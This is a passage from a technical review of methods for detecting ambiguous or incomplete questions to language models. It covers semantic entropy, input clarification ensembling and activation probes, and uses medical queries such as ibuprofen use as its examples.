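Both guarantees disappear when more than one answer can be right. Suppose a model gives yes and no equal probability. Those probabilities are exactly right if half the people who ask should get a yes, but wrong if everyone should. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any probabilities p over K answers, the epistemic uncertainty can be zero or at least log K, depending on the true probabilities p*. It is zero if p* equals p. It is at least log K if p* puts all the probability on the answer that is least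 likely under p, since p gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K. Any formula that uses only p gives the same result in both cases.

Comparing several models does not solve the problem. If each model is certain of a different answer, they disagree as much as possible, yet their average prediction may match p* exactly.

The experiments used 468 questions with several valid answers, adapted from a dataset called MAQA, and 2,553 from AmbigQA. To estimate p*, Tomov and colleagues counted how often Wikipedia linked each answer with the subject of the question. By these counts, a perfect model asked to name one princess in *Frozen* would answer Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%. They then measured how well each score ranked the questions by epistemic uncertainty, on a scale like AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Across six models, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on trivia with single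 answers, between 0.52 and 0.59 on the MAQA questions and between 0.57 and 0.67 on the AmbigQA ones. A score based on disagreement among three models fell from at least 0.85 on the single-answer trivia to about 0.5 on MAQA. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores ranked the questions backwards.

Tomov and colleagues call this performance "near-random", which is fair for MAQA but a little harsh for AmbigQA. The size of the drop, unlike the proof, depends on Wikipedia counts being a good estimate of p*. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions, so the estimates are stable, but how often people write about an answer is not the same as the share of people for whom it is right. This difference matters more for medical questions than for the question about *Frozen*.

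*MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original dataset, reported better results for entropy. As the number of valid answers grew, the probability of the top answer fell, while the combined probability of the top five stayed about the same. Entropy still helped predict whether answers to knowledge questions were factual. The models in that study had to list all the valid answers at once, whereas Tomov and colleagues asked for just one, so the results don't directly conflict.

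The proof assumes that answering is a choice among a fixed set of meanings and that the model could in principle represent p*. It covers scores computed from answers, but for scores computed from activations, Tomov and colleagues have only experimental evidence. They also exclude questions that a clarification could resolve, though these are hard to separate from the rest. Their example of unresolvable ambiguity is which drug to take for type 2 diabetes, yet a doctor would narrow that choice by asking about kidney function and heart disease. The proof also holds for incomplete questions, because the algebra doesn't depend on why p* is spread out. But it applies only while the system uses answers to the original text, because adding information to the question produces new probabilities to compare.

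### Several valid answers and missing context

The proof doesn't establish whether a score will be too high or too low in practice. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this with 539 matched sets of three questions. The first question in each set has a single right answer. The second has several and accepts any of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a detail needed to answer it. For example, a question about the first club to win three named football tournaments becomes one that refers to "all three of those tournaments" without naming them. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked them all, rewriting more than a third of the drafts of the third kind.

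The study ran 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1. Its main measure shows what would happen if a system withheld its most uncertain answers first. A score of 1 means that this removes bad answers as efficiently as possible, and 0 means that it does no better than withholding answers at random. Any definite answer to a question with missing context counts as bad. These are the averages over the five models:

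| Uncertainty score | Single-answer questions | Questions with several valid answers | Single-answer questions mixed with missing-context ones | All three kinds mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores did worse, on average, when knowledge gaps were not the only source of uncertainty. Correct replies got higher uncertainty scores when a question had several valid answers. If a question has four equally good answers, a model that has learned them all gives each a probability of 1/4, and its reply scores 2 bits of uncertainty even though any of the four would be correct. This affected two of the smaller models less, perhaps because they had learned only one of the valid answers and kept repeating it.

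Missing context had the opposite effect. The models usually stuck to one interpretation, so their answers were consistent and had high probabilities. *Why Don't You Know?* describes this as ambiguity lowering the uncertainty estimates, but the comparison is with wrong answers to complete questions. GPT-4.1's results also allow a comparison with right answers. It got 95% of the single-answer questions right, so when the study mixed these with the missing-context questions, nearly all the bad answers were to questions with missing context. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.715 on this mixture, so a typical question with missing context must have scored somewhat higher than a complete question that GPT-4.1 answered correctly.

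That signal may be weaker for health questions. A phrase like "those tournaments" visibly refers to something missing, but nothing in "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" points to pregnancy. The gaps in AmbigQA's questions are often just as hard to see. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that semantic entropy from GPT-3.5 separated AmbigQA's ambiguous questions from its clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. Three other measures of agreement among repeated answers scored between 0.56 and 0.59.

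The models in *Why Don't You Know?* asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the questions with missing context, and three of the five never did. The prompt told them to reply in one sentence and "Provide only the answer", which must have made them less likely to ask, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary chats. The prompt is a weaker objection to the uncertainty results, because a medical assistant that has to give short, direct answers would work under the same conditions. A smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, limited to scores that don't need token probabilities, showed the same decline.

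Together, the two errors can lead a medical assistant to question the wrong user. "What can I take for a mild headache?" might have three equally good answers for a particular user, which gives a score of 1.58 bits, while a model that nearly always says yes to the ibuprofen question gets a score close to 0. A system that asks a clarifying question whenever the score is high would question the first user unnecessarily and answer the second without asking for the missing details.

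Asking the model directly whether a question is ambiguous avoids this problem, but it worked poorly on older models. It had an AUROC of 0.55 in Hou and colleagues' test, and *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, by Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, describes the results of earlier prompting methods as largely equivalent to random guessing. The strongest models, such as GPT-5.5, now catch most incomplete health queries with a basic prompt, so any more elaborate score should have to beat asking directly.

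Another approach measures variation in rewrites of the question instead of in the answers. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite each query 20 times, converts the rewrites into vectors and computes the volume that the vectors span. A large volume means the rewrites differ in meaning, so the query is probably ambiguous. The method outperformed adapted versions of token probability and semantic entropy on two general datasets. But it depends on the rewrites adding different details. If all 20 only paraphrased the ibuprofen question, they would leave out pregnancy, as the original does, and the method could miss the ambiguity.

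### Input clarification ensembling

Hou and colleagues' own method adds the missing details on purpose. It has three steps.

1. A language model writes several *clarifications* of the question, each of which settles the ambiguity in a different way. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that the country is the US.
2. The answering model answers the question several times with each clarification attached, and the system groups the answers by meaning.
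3. The system compares the answers across clarifications. If they change with the clarification, the original question was ambiguous. If they vary just as much when the clarification stays the same, the uncertainty has some other cause.

The comparison uses a formula much like the one for several models in the first section, except that the model now stays fixed and the input changes. If C is the clarification, then

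H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)].

The left side is the entropy of all the answers pooled together. The first term on the right is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification, which is the part of the entropy that the clarifications explain. Hou and colleagues use this term to estimate the aleatoric uncertainty that comes from the question. The second term is the average entropy that remains after the question is clarified.

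They treat the remainder as a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty, assuming that the question's ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. That assumption is often false in medicine. For the patient with chest pain who still needs a test, the remainder would include the uncertainty about the diagnosis even if the model knew everything about cardiology.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions from AmbigQA, sampling ten answers from GPT-3.5 per input. They also tested it on instructions they had deliberately made ambiguous, such as a request to sort objects with no sorting criterion given. The table gives the AUROC for separating ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

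| Method | AmbigQA questions | Ambiguous instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Clarifications written by a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

A small Llama model, fine-tuned in under ten minutes to write clarifications, reached 0.671 on AmbigQA. As a check, the researchers added a clarification to each ambiguous input and measured it again. The aleatoric score fell sharply, as it should.

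Semantic entropy and the new method used the same answering model, so the improvement comes from changing the question. The gap between 0.717 and 0.898 comes from the source of the clarifications, since nothing else changed. GPT-3.5 could give different answers once it was given the right distinctions, and much of the remaining error came from failing to generate them. Hou and colleagues note that many of AmbigQA's ambiguities only become apparent after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

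Clear questions still scored above zero, averaging 0.28 with GPT-written clarifications, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones. Some clarifications probably changed the meaning of questions that were already clear. Random variation also contributes, because the sets of ten answers sampled for each clarification will differ a little even if the clarifications are irrelevant. With five clarifications, ten samples for each and two possible answers, this effect is roughly 0.06 bits by a standard approximation, and it grows with the number of possible answers. A builder therefore needs to measure the scores of clear questions before deciding which scores are high.

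### The ibuprofen question in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 70% of the people who type "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" are healthy adults, who should get a yes, and that 30% have a contraindication such as late pregnancy, kidney disease or use of a blood thinner, and should get a no. Suppose also that the model answers correctly 95% of the time when the prompt says which group the person is in.

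| Case | Share of askers | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy adult | 70% | 95% | 5% |
| Contraindication | 30% | 5% | 95% |
| Pooled | 100% | 68% | 32% |

The pooled share of yeses is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. The total entropy is therefore

H(0.68, 0.32) = 0.90 bits.

Within each case the answers split 95 to 5, which has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so that is also the average that remains after clarification. Subtracting it leaves

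0.90 − 0.29 = 0.62 bits

from the missing facts (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding). About two thirds of the uncertainty would disappear if the system found out whether the user had a contraindication.

Now suppose that the same model gets the question without any clarification. It assumes a healthy adult and answers yes 97% of the time. The entropy of those answers is

H(0.97, 0.03) = 0.19 bits.

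Semantic entropy would give this value with a very large number of samples. With ten samples, the model would answer yes every time in about 74% of trials, giving a score of exactly 0. The 0.90 bits appear only when the system makes the model consider the other case.

In Tomov and colleagues' terms, this model also has a large epistemic error. If 70% of askers should get a yes and the model answers yes 97% of the time, the divergence between the two distributions is 0.67 bits. Yet the model may have learned that ibuprofen is unsafe in late pregnancy and fail to apply this to a user who hasn't mentioned being pregnant. The clarifications can reveal the uncertainty because they prompt the model to use that knowledge.

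The result depends heavily on the share of askers with a contraindication. If that share were 10% instead of 30%, the missing facts would account for 0.30 bits, and at 1% for only 0.04. A builder may not know the true shares, and the clarifications a model generates are a poor substitute for a survey of users. If the model lists one healthy case and one contraindication and the system weights them equally, the score rises to 0.71 bits. That errs on the side of caution for a dangerous drug, but a system that weighted every remote possibility this heavily would ask far too many questions.

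### What it costs and when it fails

Input clarification ensembling takes many more model calls than the other scores. The table assumes ten samples per input and five clarifications.

| Score | Model calls for one question | Special access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | 1 or 2 | None |
| Semantic entropy | 10, plus grouping | None if it uses answer counts |
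| Input clarification ensembling | 51, plus grouping | None |

The number of answers needed grows quickly if the system considers several missing facts at once. Four yes-or-no facts, such as pregnancy, kidney disease, blood thinners and a past ulcer, have 16 combinations, so generating ten answers for each would take 160 answers. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, need answers for every such combination because their extension also divides the score among the phrases of the question.

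The system can make many of these calls at the same time, so the user's wait need not grow as fast as the cost. But Liu and colleagues argue that medical question answering needs something faster, and their measured running times are part of their case for using activations instead. For yes-or-no questions, if the provider reveals token probabilities, the system can save money by reading the probability of "yes" once for each clarification, which cuts the number of answers from 50 to five. None of these studies tested that shortcut on health questions.

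The more serious weakness is that the method measures only the ambiguity that its clarifications bring up. Suppose the model clarifies the ibuprofen question by specifying a headache, a sprained ankle or period pain. The answer is yes 95% of the time in each case, so the total entropy is 0.29 bits and the part due to missing facts is 0. The question is therefore scored as clear, and the score would look just as precise after a thousand samples. Even a model that can describe the contraindications may not mention them in its clarifications. If each clarification has a 5% chance of mentioning one, ten independent clarifications will all miss them about 60% of the time.

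Naming a risk such as lithium doesn't help either if the model never learned about the interaction, because it will still answer yes and the score will not change.

Hou and colleagues' rules for handling refusals could create a further problem in a medical system. They treat replies such as "I'm sorry" or "cannot be determined" as unknown, and discard a clarification as invalid if every answer to it is unknown. This makes sense for trivia, where a clarification may describe something that doesn't exist. But a cautious medical model may refuse to advise a pregnant user at all. The rule would then remove pregnancy from the calculation and leave only the cases in which the answer is yes. Referral to a clinician should count as an answer, so that a switch from "yes" to "ask your doctor" raises the score.

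For questions about a named drug, a builder can take the clarifications from the contraindications and interactions on the drug's official label instead of having the model generate them. Hou and colleagues got better results with supplied clarifications, which suggests that this would help, though they did not test it in medicine. The label also shows which answer should change, so the builder can check the model's knowledge of each case in advance. Open-ended complaints such as "Why am I so tired?" are harder because they name no drug, and no label lists the facts that would change the answer.

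## Measuring ambiguity from hidden activations

A model may answer yes 97% of the time both to "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" and to the same question from someone who adds that they are 30, healthy and on no other medicines. Any score computed from those answers would be the same for both questions. The model's hidden activations might still distinguish them, because the model has processed different text in each case.

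Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that a model's activations hold at least as much information about the question as its token probabilities, which hold at least as much as the meanings of its answers. The model computes the probabilities from the activations, and a scoring method may then group the answers by meaning. Each step can lose information about the question but can't add any. In one of their examples, the sampled answers to a maths question all give the same wrong result, but the activations still lie close to a direction linked with uncertainty.

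A builder can use this to decide where to look, but not to determine whether a usable signal is there. Liang and colleagues examine their ordering by predicting whether answers are correct, and they don't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Finding out whether activations reflect missing facts requires a large set of questions labeled as ambiguous or not.

### CV-MedBench

Liu and colleagues built such a set, called CV-MedBench, from three public collections of multiple-choice medical questions. MedQA and MedMCQA cover common subjects such as pathology and physiology, while MedExQA covers less common ones such as occupational therapy. A language model such as GPT-4o wrote the ambiguous half of each pair, following instructions that gave examples of the three kinds of change:

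- **Removing context:** a 60-year-old man with diabetes, a foot ulcer, fever and chills becomes a man with an infected wound who feels unwell.
- **Vaguer wording:** methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis becomes "a new medication for joint pain".
- **Mild contradiction:** a newborn with jaundice becomes one who looks healthy but has a very high level of bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, which is "probably not serious".

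The language model chose which changes to make and could combine them.

Two people then checked 200 of the rewrites against the originals. On average, they judged that 97.5% kept the medical topic, 96% contained genuine ambiguity and 99% read naturally. These figures are the shares of rewrites that passed, although Liu and colleagues call them agreement rates. Neither person assessed whether the lost details would change the right answer, which is what makes a question incomplete.

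In the printed example, the missing details do matter. The clear version describes a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, who has had burning on urination for a day, with a normal temperature and no tenderness over the kidneys. The rewrite keeps the pregnancy and the worsening pain but drops her age, the week of pregnancy, the temperature and the examination. A fever or tenderness over the kidneys would suggest a kidney infection, which in pregnancy usually needs hospital treatment. The week matters because doctors avoid some antibiotics early in pregnancy and others near the birth. The rewrite is also shorter, at 37 words instead of about 95, so a probe might learn to detect length instead of ambiguity.

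The training set has 800 pairs from MedQA and 800 from MedMCQA. The test set has 5,029 pairs: 1,273 from MedQA, 2,816 from MedMCQA and 940 from MedExQA. None of the training questions come from MedExQA, so its pairs test how well the probe works on unfamiliar specialties.

### Training the probe

Each of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, for each token. A token's activations can depend only on that token and the text before it, so only the activations of the prompt's last token can reflect the whole question. Liu and colleagues build their probe, AU-Probe (short for aleatoric uncertainty probe), in three steps.

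1. They give the model the clear and ambiguous versions separately and record the last token's activations after every layer.
2. For each layer, they train a logistic classifier on those activations, with clear questions labelled 0 and ambiguous ones labelled 1.
3. They compare the layers by AUROC and keep the classifier from the best one.

The score for a question is

û = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

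Here a is the list of activations at the chosen layer, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, with z = 0 giving 0.5. For a question with label u, training tries to reduce

−u ln û − (1 − u) ln(1 − û),

which punishes confident mistakes heavily. An ambiguous question that scores 0.9 costs 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 costs 2.30.

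This kind of classifier can only separate the two groups with a flat boundary. To see whether a flat boundary would be enough, Liu and colleagues first projected the activations onto the two directions in which they varied most. In several layers, clear and ambiguous questions formed distinct clusters.

The best layer was 9 for Qwen2.5-7B, 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and 30 for BioMistral-7B. The best layers are far apart even for the two Llama models, which have the same number of layers, so a builder has to repeat the search for each model.

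The main probes used 30% of the training data, or 960 questions, which appears to mean 240 pairs from each source. Even 64 questions were enough to beat the other methods in the comparison. But with 960 training questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B has over four times as many weights as examples. A linear classifier with that many weights can usually fit its training examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its performance on new questions counts as evidence.

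Liu and colleagues start from a definition of aleatoric uncertainty as an entropy, but they train the probe on labels of 0 and 1 because people find it hard to agree on finer grades. A score of 0.7 therefore estimates the chance that a question belongs with the rewrites, not an entropy of 0.7 bits. Liu and colleagues argue that the score still reflects degrees of ambiguity because it varies continuously. That is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by removing one fact, then two, then three, and checking that the score rises each time.

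### How well the probe detects rewritten questions

The table gives each probe's AUROC, followed by its calibration error. The calibration error is the gap between the average score in a range of scores and the share of questions in that range that are ambiguous, averaged over all the ranges.

| Model | MedQA questions | MedMCQA questions | MedExQA questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9998 / 0.052 | 0.9999 / 0.104 | 0.9987 / 0.249 |
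| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 / 0.041 | 0.969 / 0.098 | 0.887 / 0.184 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.998 / 0.191 | 0.991 / 0.213 | 0.955 / 0.252 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.9997 / 0.038 | 0.996 / 0.106 | 0.978 / 0.228 |

On the same questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.62. Asking the model about the question's clarity did better with Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.71 to 0.83, but ranged from 0.44 to 0.76 with the other models. Neither method was trained on CV-MedBench, whereas the probe learned from hundreds of labelled rewrites, so part of its lead comes from the labels.

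On MedExQA with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored almost every ambiguous question higher than almost every clear one, but its scores were miscalibrated by about 25 percentage points on average. A cut-off chosen on familiar questions may therefore work badly in a new specialty, even though a better cut-off exists. Half of the test questions are ambiguous by design, so a builder would also have to recalibrate the scores if a different share of users' questions were ambiguous.

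Liu and colleagues tested transfer more strictly by training probes on one source at a time. Probes trained only on MedQA had AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.997 on MedMCQA and from 0.86 to 0.9996 on MedExQA. The training source made a large difference for the Llama-3.1-8B probe, which had an AUROC on MedExQA of 0.864 after training on MedQA and 0.993 after training on MedMCQA. The probes transferred well, but every ambiguous question came from the same rewriting instructions, so these results don't show how the probes would handle questions that patients leave incomplete.

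The results also combine the three kinds of rewriting. Missing facts are probably the hardest kind to detect because, unlike ambiguous wording, they leave no trace in the text, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) notes. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) found a related difference in an experiment with invented words. The models' activations changed, especially in the middle layers, when a sentence settled the meaning of an ambiguous word, but not when it narrowed a general word to a more specific one. The specific words may have been too similar to the general one for a difference to show, but the finding is a reason to report separate results for rewrites that only remove context.

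Probes also work on newer models. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained last-token probes on six open models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They used maths problems, questions about a passage, and questions to which nobody knows the answer. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the models. When they shuffled the labels, it fell to about 0.5, the level expected by chance.

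Probes performed worse when tested on a different dataset with the same kind of missing information. Those trained on one set of incomplete maths problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another, and those transferred between two sets of passages that lacked the answer scored 0.77 to 0.90. Different research groups made these datasets, so this drop is probably a better guide to what a builder should expect than the transfer within CV-MedBench. When the kind of missing information also changed, results varied so much by model and layer that Kamiński and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

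### The score after the user replies

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user tells Llama-3.1-8B about a red, itchy rash on one arm and asks what to put on it. The probe scores the question 0.82, so the system asks for the user's age, medical history and current medicines, how long the rash has lasted, and any other symptoms or recent exposures. The user replies that the rash appeared the day before, after they used a new scented lotion, and that there is no pain, swelling, spread or fever. The score falls to 0.39, and the model recommends hydrocortisone cream and, if the itching is severe, an antihistamine such as diphenhydramine.

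In the formula, z fell from about 1.5 to −0.4, as it should if the probe works. The system then treated the question as clear, but the user had never given an age, a medical history or a list of medicines. Age could have changed the advice, because doctors generally advise older people to avoid diphenhydramine, which can cause confusion and falls.

The user's second message also repeated the whole question. In a real chat, people often reply with only the missing details, so the information is spread over several turns. Kamiński and colleagues tested this with 423 conversations about maths, programming and turning data into sentences, in which the user revealed one requirement at a time. Probes trained on single questions work best at the middle and late layers, but at those layers they scored only 0.20 to 0.55 on the conversations for three of the four models tested. They typically classified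 a conversation as having enough information one or two turns too early.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, although a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages did equally well. None of these conversations was medical, but a builder who wants to rescore a question after each reply should still train and test the probe on conversations.

### Running time

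Liu and colleagues measured how many seconds each method took per question on one Nvidia A40 graphics card.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | BioMistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model how clear the question is | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| Token probability | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| AU-Probe | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Semantic entropy | 10.45 | 10.22 | 20.97 | 26.18 |

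The times for token probability and AU-Probe appear to include writing the answer, since neither method needs much other computation. The probe took less than 0.1 seconds longer than token probability. It also produces its score before the model writes anything, so a system that decides to ask a question can skip writing the answer.

The probe is therefore about 9 to 21 times faster than semantic entropy, but it is no faster than asking the model directly. The comparison leaves out input clarification ensembling, which needs even more answers than semantic entropy.

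### Ambiguity in one to three neurons

A probe on thousands of activations doesn't show which of them matter. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest group of neurons that could be used to detect an ambiguous question. They used trivia questions from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, a set in which the answer depends on a time or place. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" is ambiguous until the user names a country. The clear questions were versions of the ambiguous ones with the missing detail added. The researchers trained each probe on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, then tested it on 1,000 more of each.

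Instead of using only the last token, they averaged the activations over all T tokens of the prompt, a step known as mean pooling:

h̄ = (1/T) Σ hₜ.

They then trained a logistic classifier on the averages at layer 14. It labelled 90.7% to 97.1% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and dataset. Three ways of prompting the same models to identify ambiguous questions were 47% to 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. *Trick or Neat* (2025) similarly found that direct prompting was unreliable for ambiguous words, grammar and sounds, while linear probes sometimes exceeded 90% accuracy.

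To find the important activations, Zhang and colleagues ranked them by the size of their weights in the probe. They added random noise to the top one, then the top two, and so on, and measured how far the probe's accuracy fell. They call the group that caused the largest drop *ambiguity-encoding neurons*, where a "neuron" is one position in the list of activations. The group had one neuron in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B, and for each model they found the same neurons with both datasets. New probes that used only these neurons did almost as well as the full ones.

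| Model | Neurons used | AmbigQA, full probe | AmbigQA, those neurons only | SituatedQA, full probe | SituatedQA, those neurons only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 90.7% | 88.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95.3% | 92.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

It is surprising that a single neuron's average activation is so informative, but it may reflect prompt length rather than ambiguity. The clear questions are longer because they contain added details. If a neuron has a huge value at the first token and small values elsewhere, its average shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

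The small probes also raised few false alarms on a different dataset, TriviaQA, where they flagged between 1.5% and 11.3% of 1,000 mostly clear questions as ambiguous.

The signal appeared in very early layers. Accuracy levelled off before layer 5 in all three models, and the one-neuron probe for Gemma 7B passed 90% by layer 2. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models recognise ambiguity before they start to answer. The probes could instead be relying on simple properties of the wording, which are available from the start.

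These accuracies are far above other methods' results on AmbigQA, and the choice of clear questions may explain part of the difference. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that needs no training on labelled questions. It uses a model's internals to pick important words, changes those words slightly and measures whether the answers disagree. On 500 AmbigQA questions, each with a Wikipedia passage attached, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.56. Semantic entropy did about as badly, at 0.49 to 0.56.

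### Changing the neurons to change the answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To see whether their neurons affect what a model does, Zhang and colleagues changed the activations while the model was processing a question, a technique called *activation steering*. They collected the activations for 100 ambiguous questions that the model had declined or queried and 100 clear questions that it had answered. They then found the main direction along which the two groups differed, Δ, and added a multiple of it:

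h̃ = h̄ + α (m ⊙ Δ).

The number α sets the strength of the change. The mask m is a list of ones and zeros that limits the change to chosen neurons, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists position by position.

The test used 500 ambiguous questions from each dataset, all of which the model had originally answered directly, so the abstention rate started at 0%. GPT-4.1 judged whether each new reply was an abstention, meaning either a refusal or a request for clarification. The table shows the abstention rates after steering.

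| Model | AmbigQA, ambiguity neurons only | AmbigQA, all neurons | SituatedQA, ambiguity neurons only | SituatedQA, all neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 18.0% | 68.8% | 23.8% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 62.8% | 50.4% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.2% | 53.6% | 11.6% | 56.8% |

Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer 17% to 56% of the ambiguous questions they had abstained from answering. The neurons therefore influence whether a model answers, strongly in Llama 3.1 8B and modestly in the other two models.

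It is unclear whether the steering direction represents ambiguity. It comes from comparing questions that the model declined or queried with questions that it answered, so it may mostly encode a tendency to decline. If so, steering would make the model decline clear questions too. Zhang and colleagues did not report how steering affects clear questions, because they propose to use it only after the probe has flagged a question as ambiguous.

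The replies printed in the paper would not help a patient much either. After steering, Mistral's reply was that the answer depended on the context, and Llama's was that it could not search for a specific video. Gemma's reply to a question about who the prime minister of Iraq was stated that it had no access to real-time information. None of the three replies included a question about the missing detail. A simpler approach for a medical assistant would be to leave the activations unchanged and use the probe's score to trigger a question.

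### Probes for other kinds of uncertainty

Before anyone applied probes to medical questions, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used them to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, one token at a time. The next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is almost certainly "Sweden", so a model's uncertainty about it is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, and the uncertainty that remains even in a perfect model is aleatoric.

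Nobody can label every token in ordinary text this way by hand, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a substitute for the truth. They picked tokens at which a small model's next-token prediction was uncertain. They labelled that uncertainty epistemic if the large model's prediction was almost certain, and aleatoric if it was about as uncertain as the small model's. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

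To keep the probe from just measuring total uncertainty, the researchers limited the main test to tokens with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits under the small model. They also gave both groups the same mix of preceding tokens, so the probe couldn't use those to tell the groups apart. With LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 65B as the large one, the probe's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy. Although trained only on Wikipedia articles, the probe still reached 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer sites. These figures exclude borderline tokens. Including them all lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 75%.

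This is some of the best evidence that activations distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, but the aleatoric uncertainty here comes mostly from the many ways to continue a sentence, including different wordings of the same advice. The method also mislabels the small model's uncertainty as aleatoric when both models lack the same fact.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither labels nor a larger model. They gave the small model the prompt followed by one of the model's own guesses, then repeated the prompt. They expected the model to copy the guess if it lacked knowledge, and to be less influenced by the guess if the prompt had many valid continuations. The resulting score had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.71 for LLaMA models but only about 0.54 for Pythia, another family of open models.

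Many other probes are meant to detect gaps in the model's knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a statement is true and semantic-entropy probes, which estimate semantic entropy from a single pass through the model instead of from many sampled answers. These take little compute, but even a perfect semantic-entropy probe would miss the incomplete questions that semantic entropy misses.

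Some papers on uncertainty deliberately set ambiguity aside. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions to separate factual uncertainty from ambiguity. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates whether a model knows enough to answer a query, treats ambiguity in its test questions as negligible. Although these papers' scores are called measures of uncertainty, they probably won't detect missing facts in a question.

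Medical tools that check the model's output have the same limitation. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) runs a model on a hospital discharge summary with and without the patient's record. It uses the difference, among many other signals, to find statements that the record doesn't support. Its best classifiers reached AUROCs of about 0.89 to 0.94. This method could catch an invented detail in a summary, but it can't detect that a patient didn't mention a pregnancy.

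### Who can use a probe

A probe needs the model's activations, so the builder must either run an open model or work for the company that runs a closed one. Probes can't be used with commercial services that return only text, which Liu and colleagues list as a main limitation of AU-Probe. The builder also needs labelled questions and some time to train the probe. The probe's weights fit one layer of one model, so changing the model means training a new probe. Even a new system prompt could shift the activations enough that the probe would need to be tested again.

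Chen and colleagues offer a version of their method for closed models. It rewords the question by swapping in synonyms, expanding contractions or adding an opening such as "Hey so", then checks whether the model's answers still agree. On text questions, its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.65. Asking the model directly whether a question is incomplete is probably a better start, since the strongest closed models already catch most incomplete health queries that way.

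A builder could also run a small open model alongside the closed one, only to read the small model's activations. Whether a question is incomplete doesn't depend on which model answers it, so a probe on the small model could screen questions for the closed one. None of these studies tried this. The main risk is that the small model may not have enough medical knowledge to recognize what a question leaves out.

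Access to the activations doesn't help when the user is mistaken. Liu and colleagues warn that AU-Probe assesses only how a question is worded and can't check the question against the patient's real condition.

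## Checking what the probe has learned

A probe could reach a very high AUROC on CV-MedBench without detecting missing information. Liu and colleagues state that the two versions of each question "differ only in ambiguity level", but the pair they print, about a pregnant woman with burning on urination, also differs in style. The clear version gives her temperature, blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate and oxygen level, and mentions "costovertebral angle tenderness". The ambiguous rewrite is shorter, has no numbers or technical terms, and asks for "the best way to help her". A classifier that could only tell exam prose from everyday prose would get this pair right.

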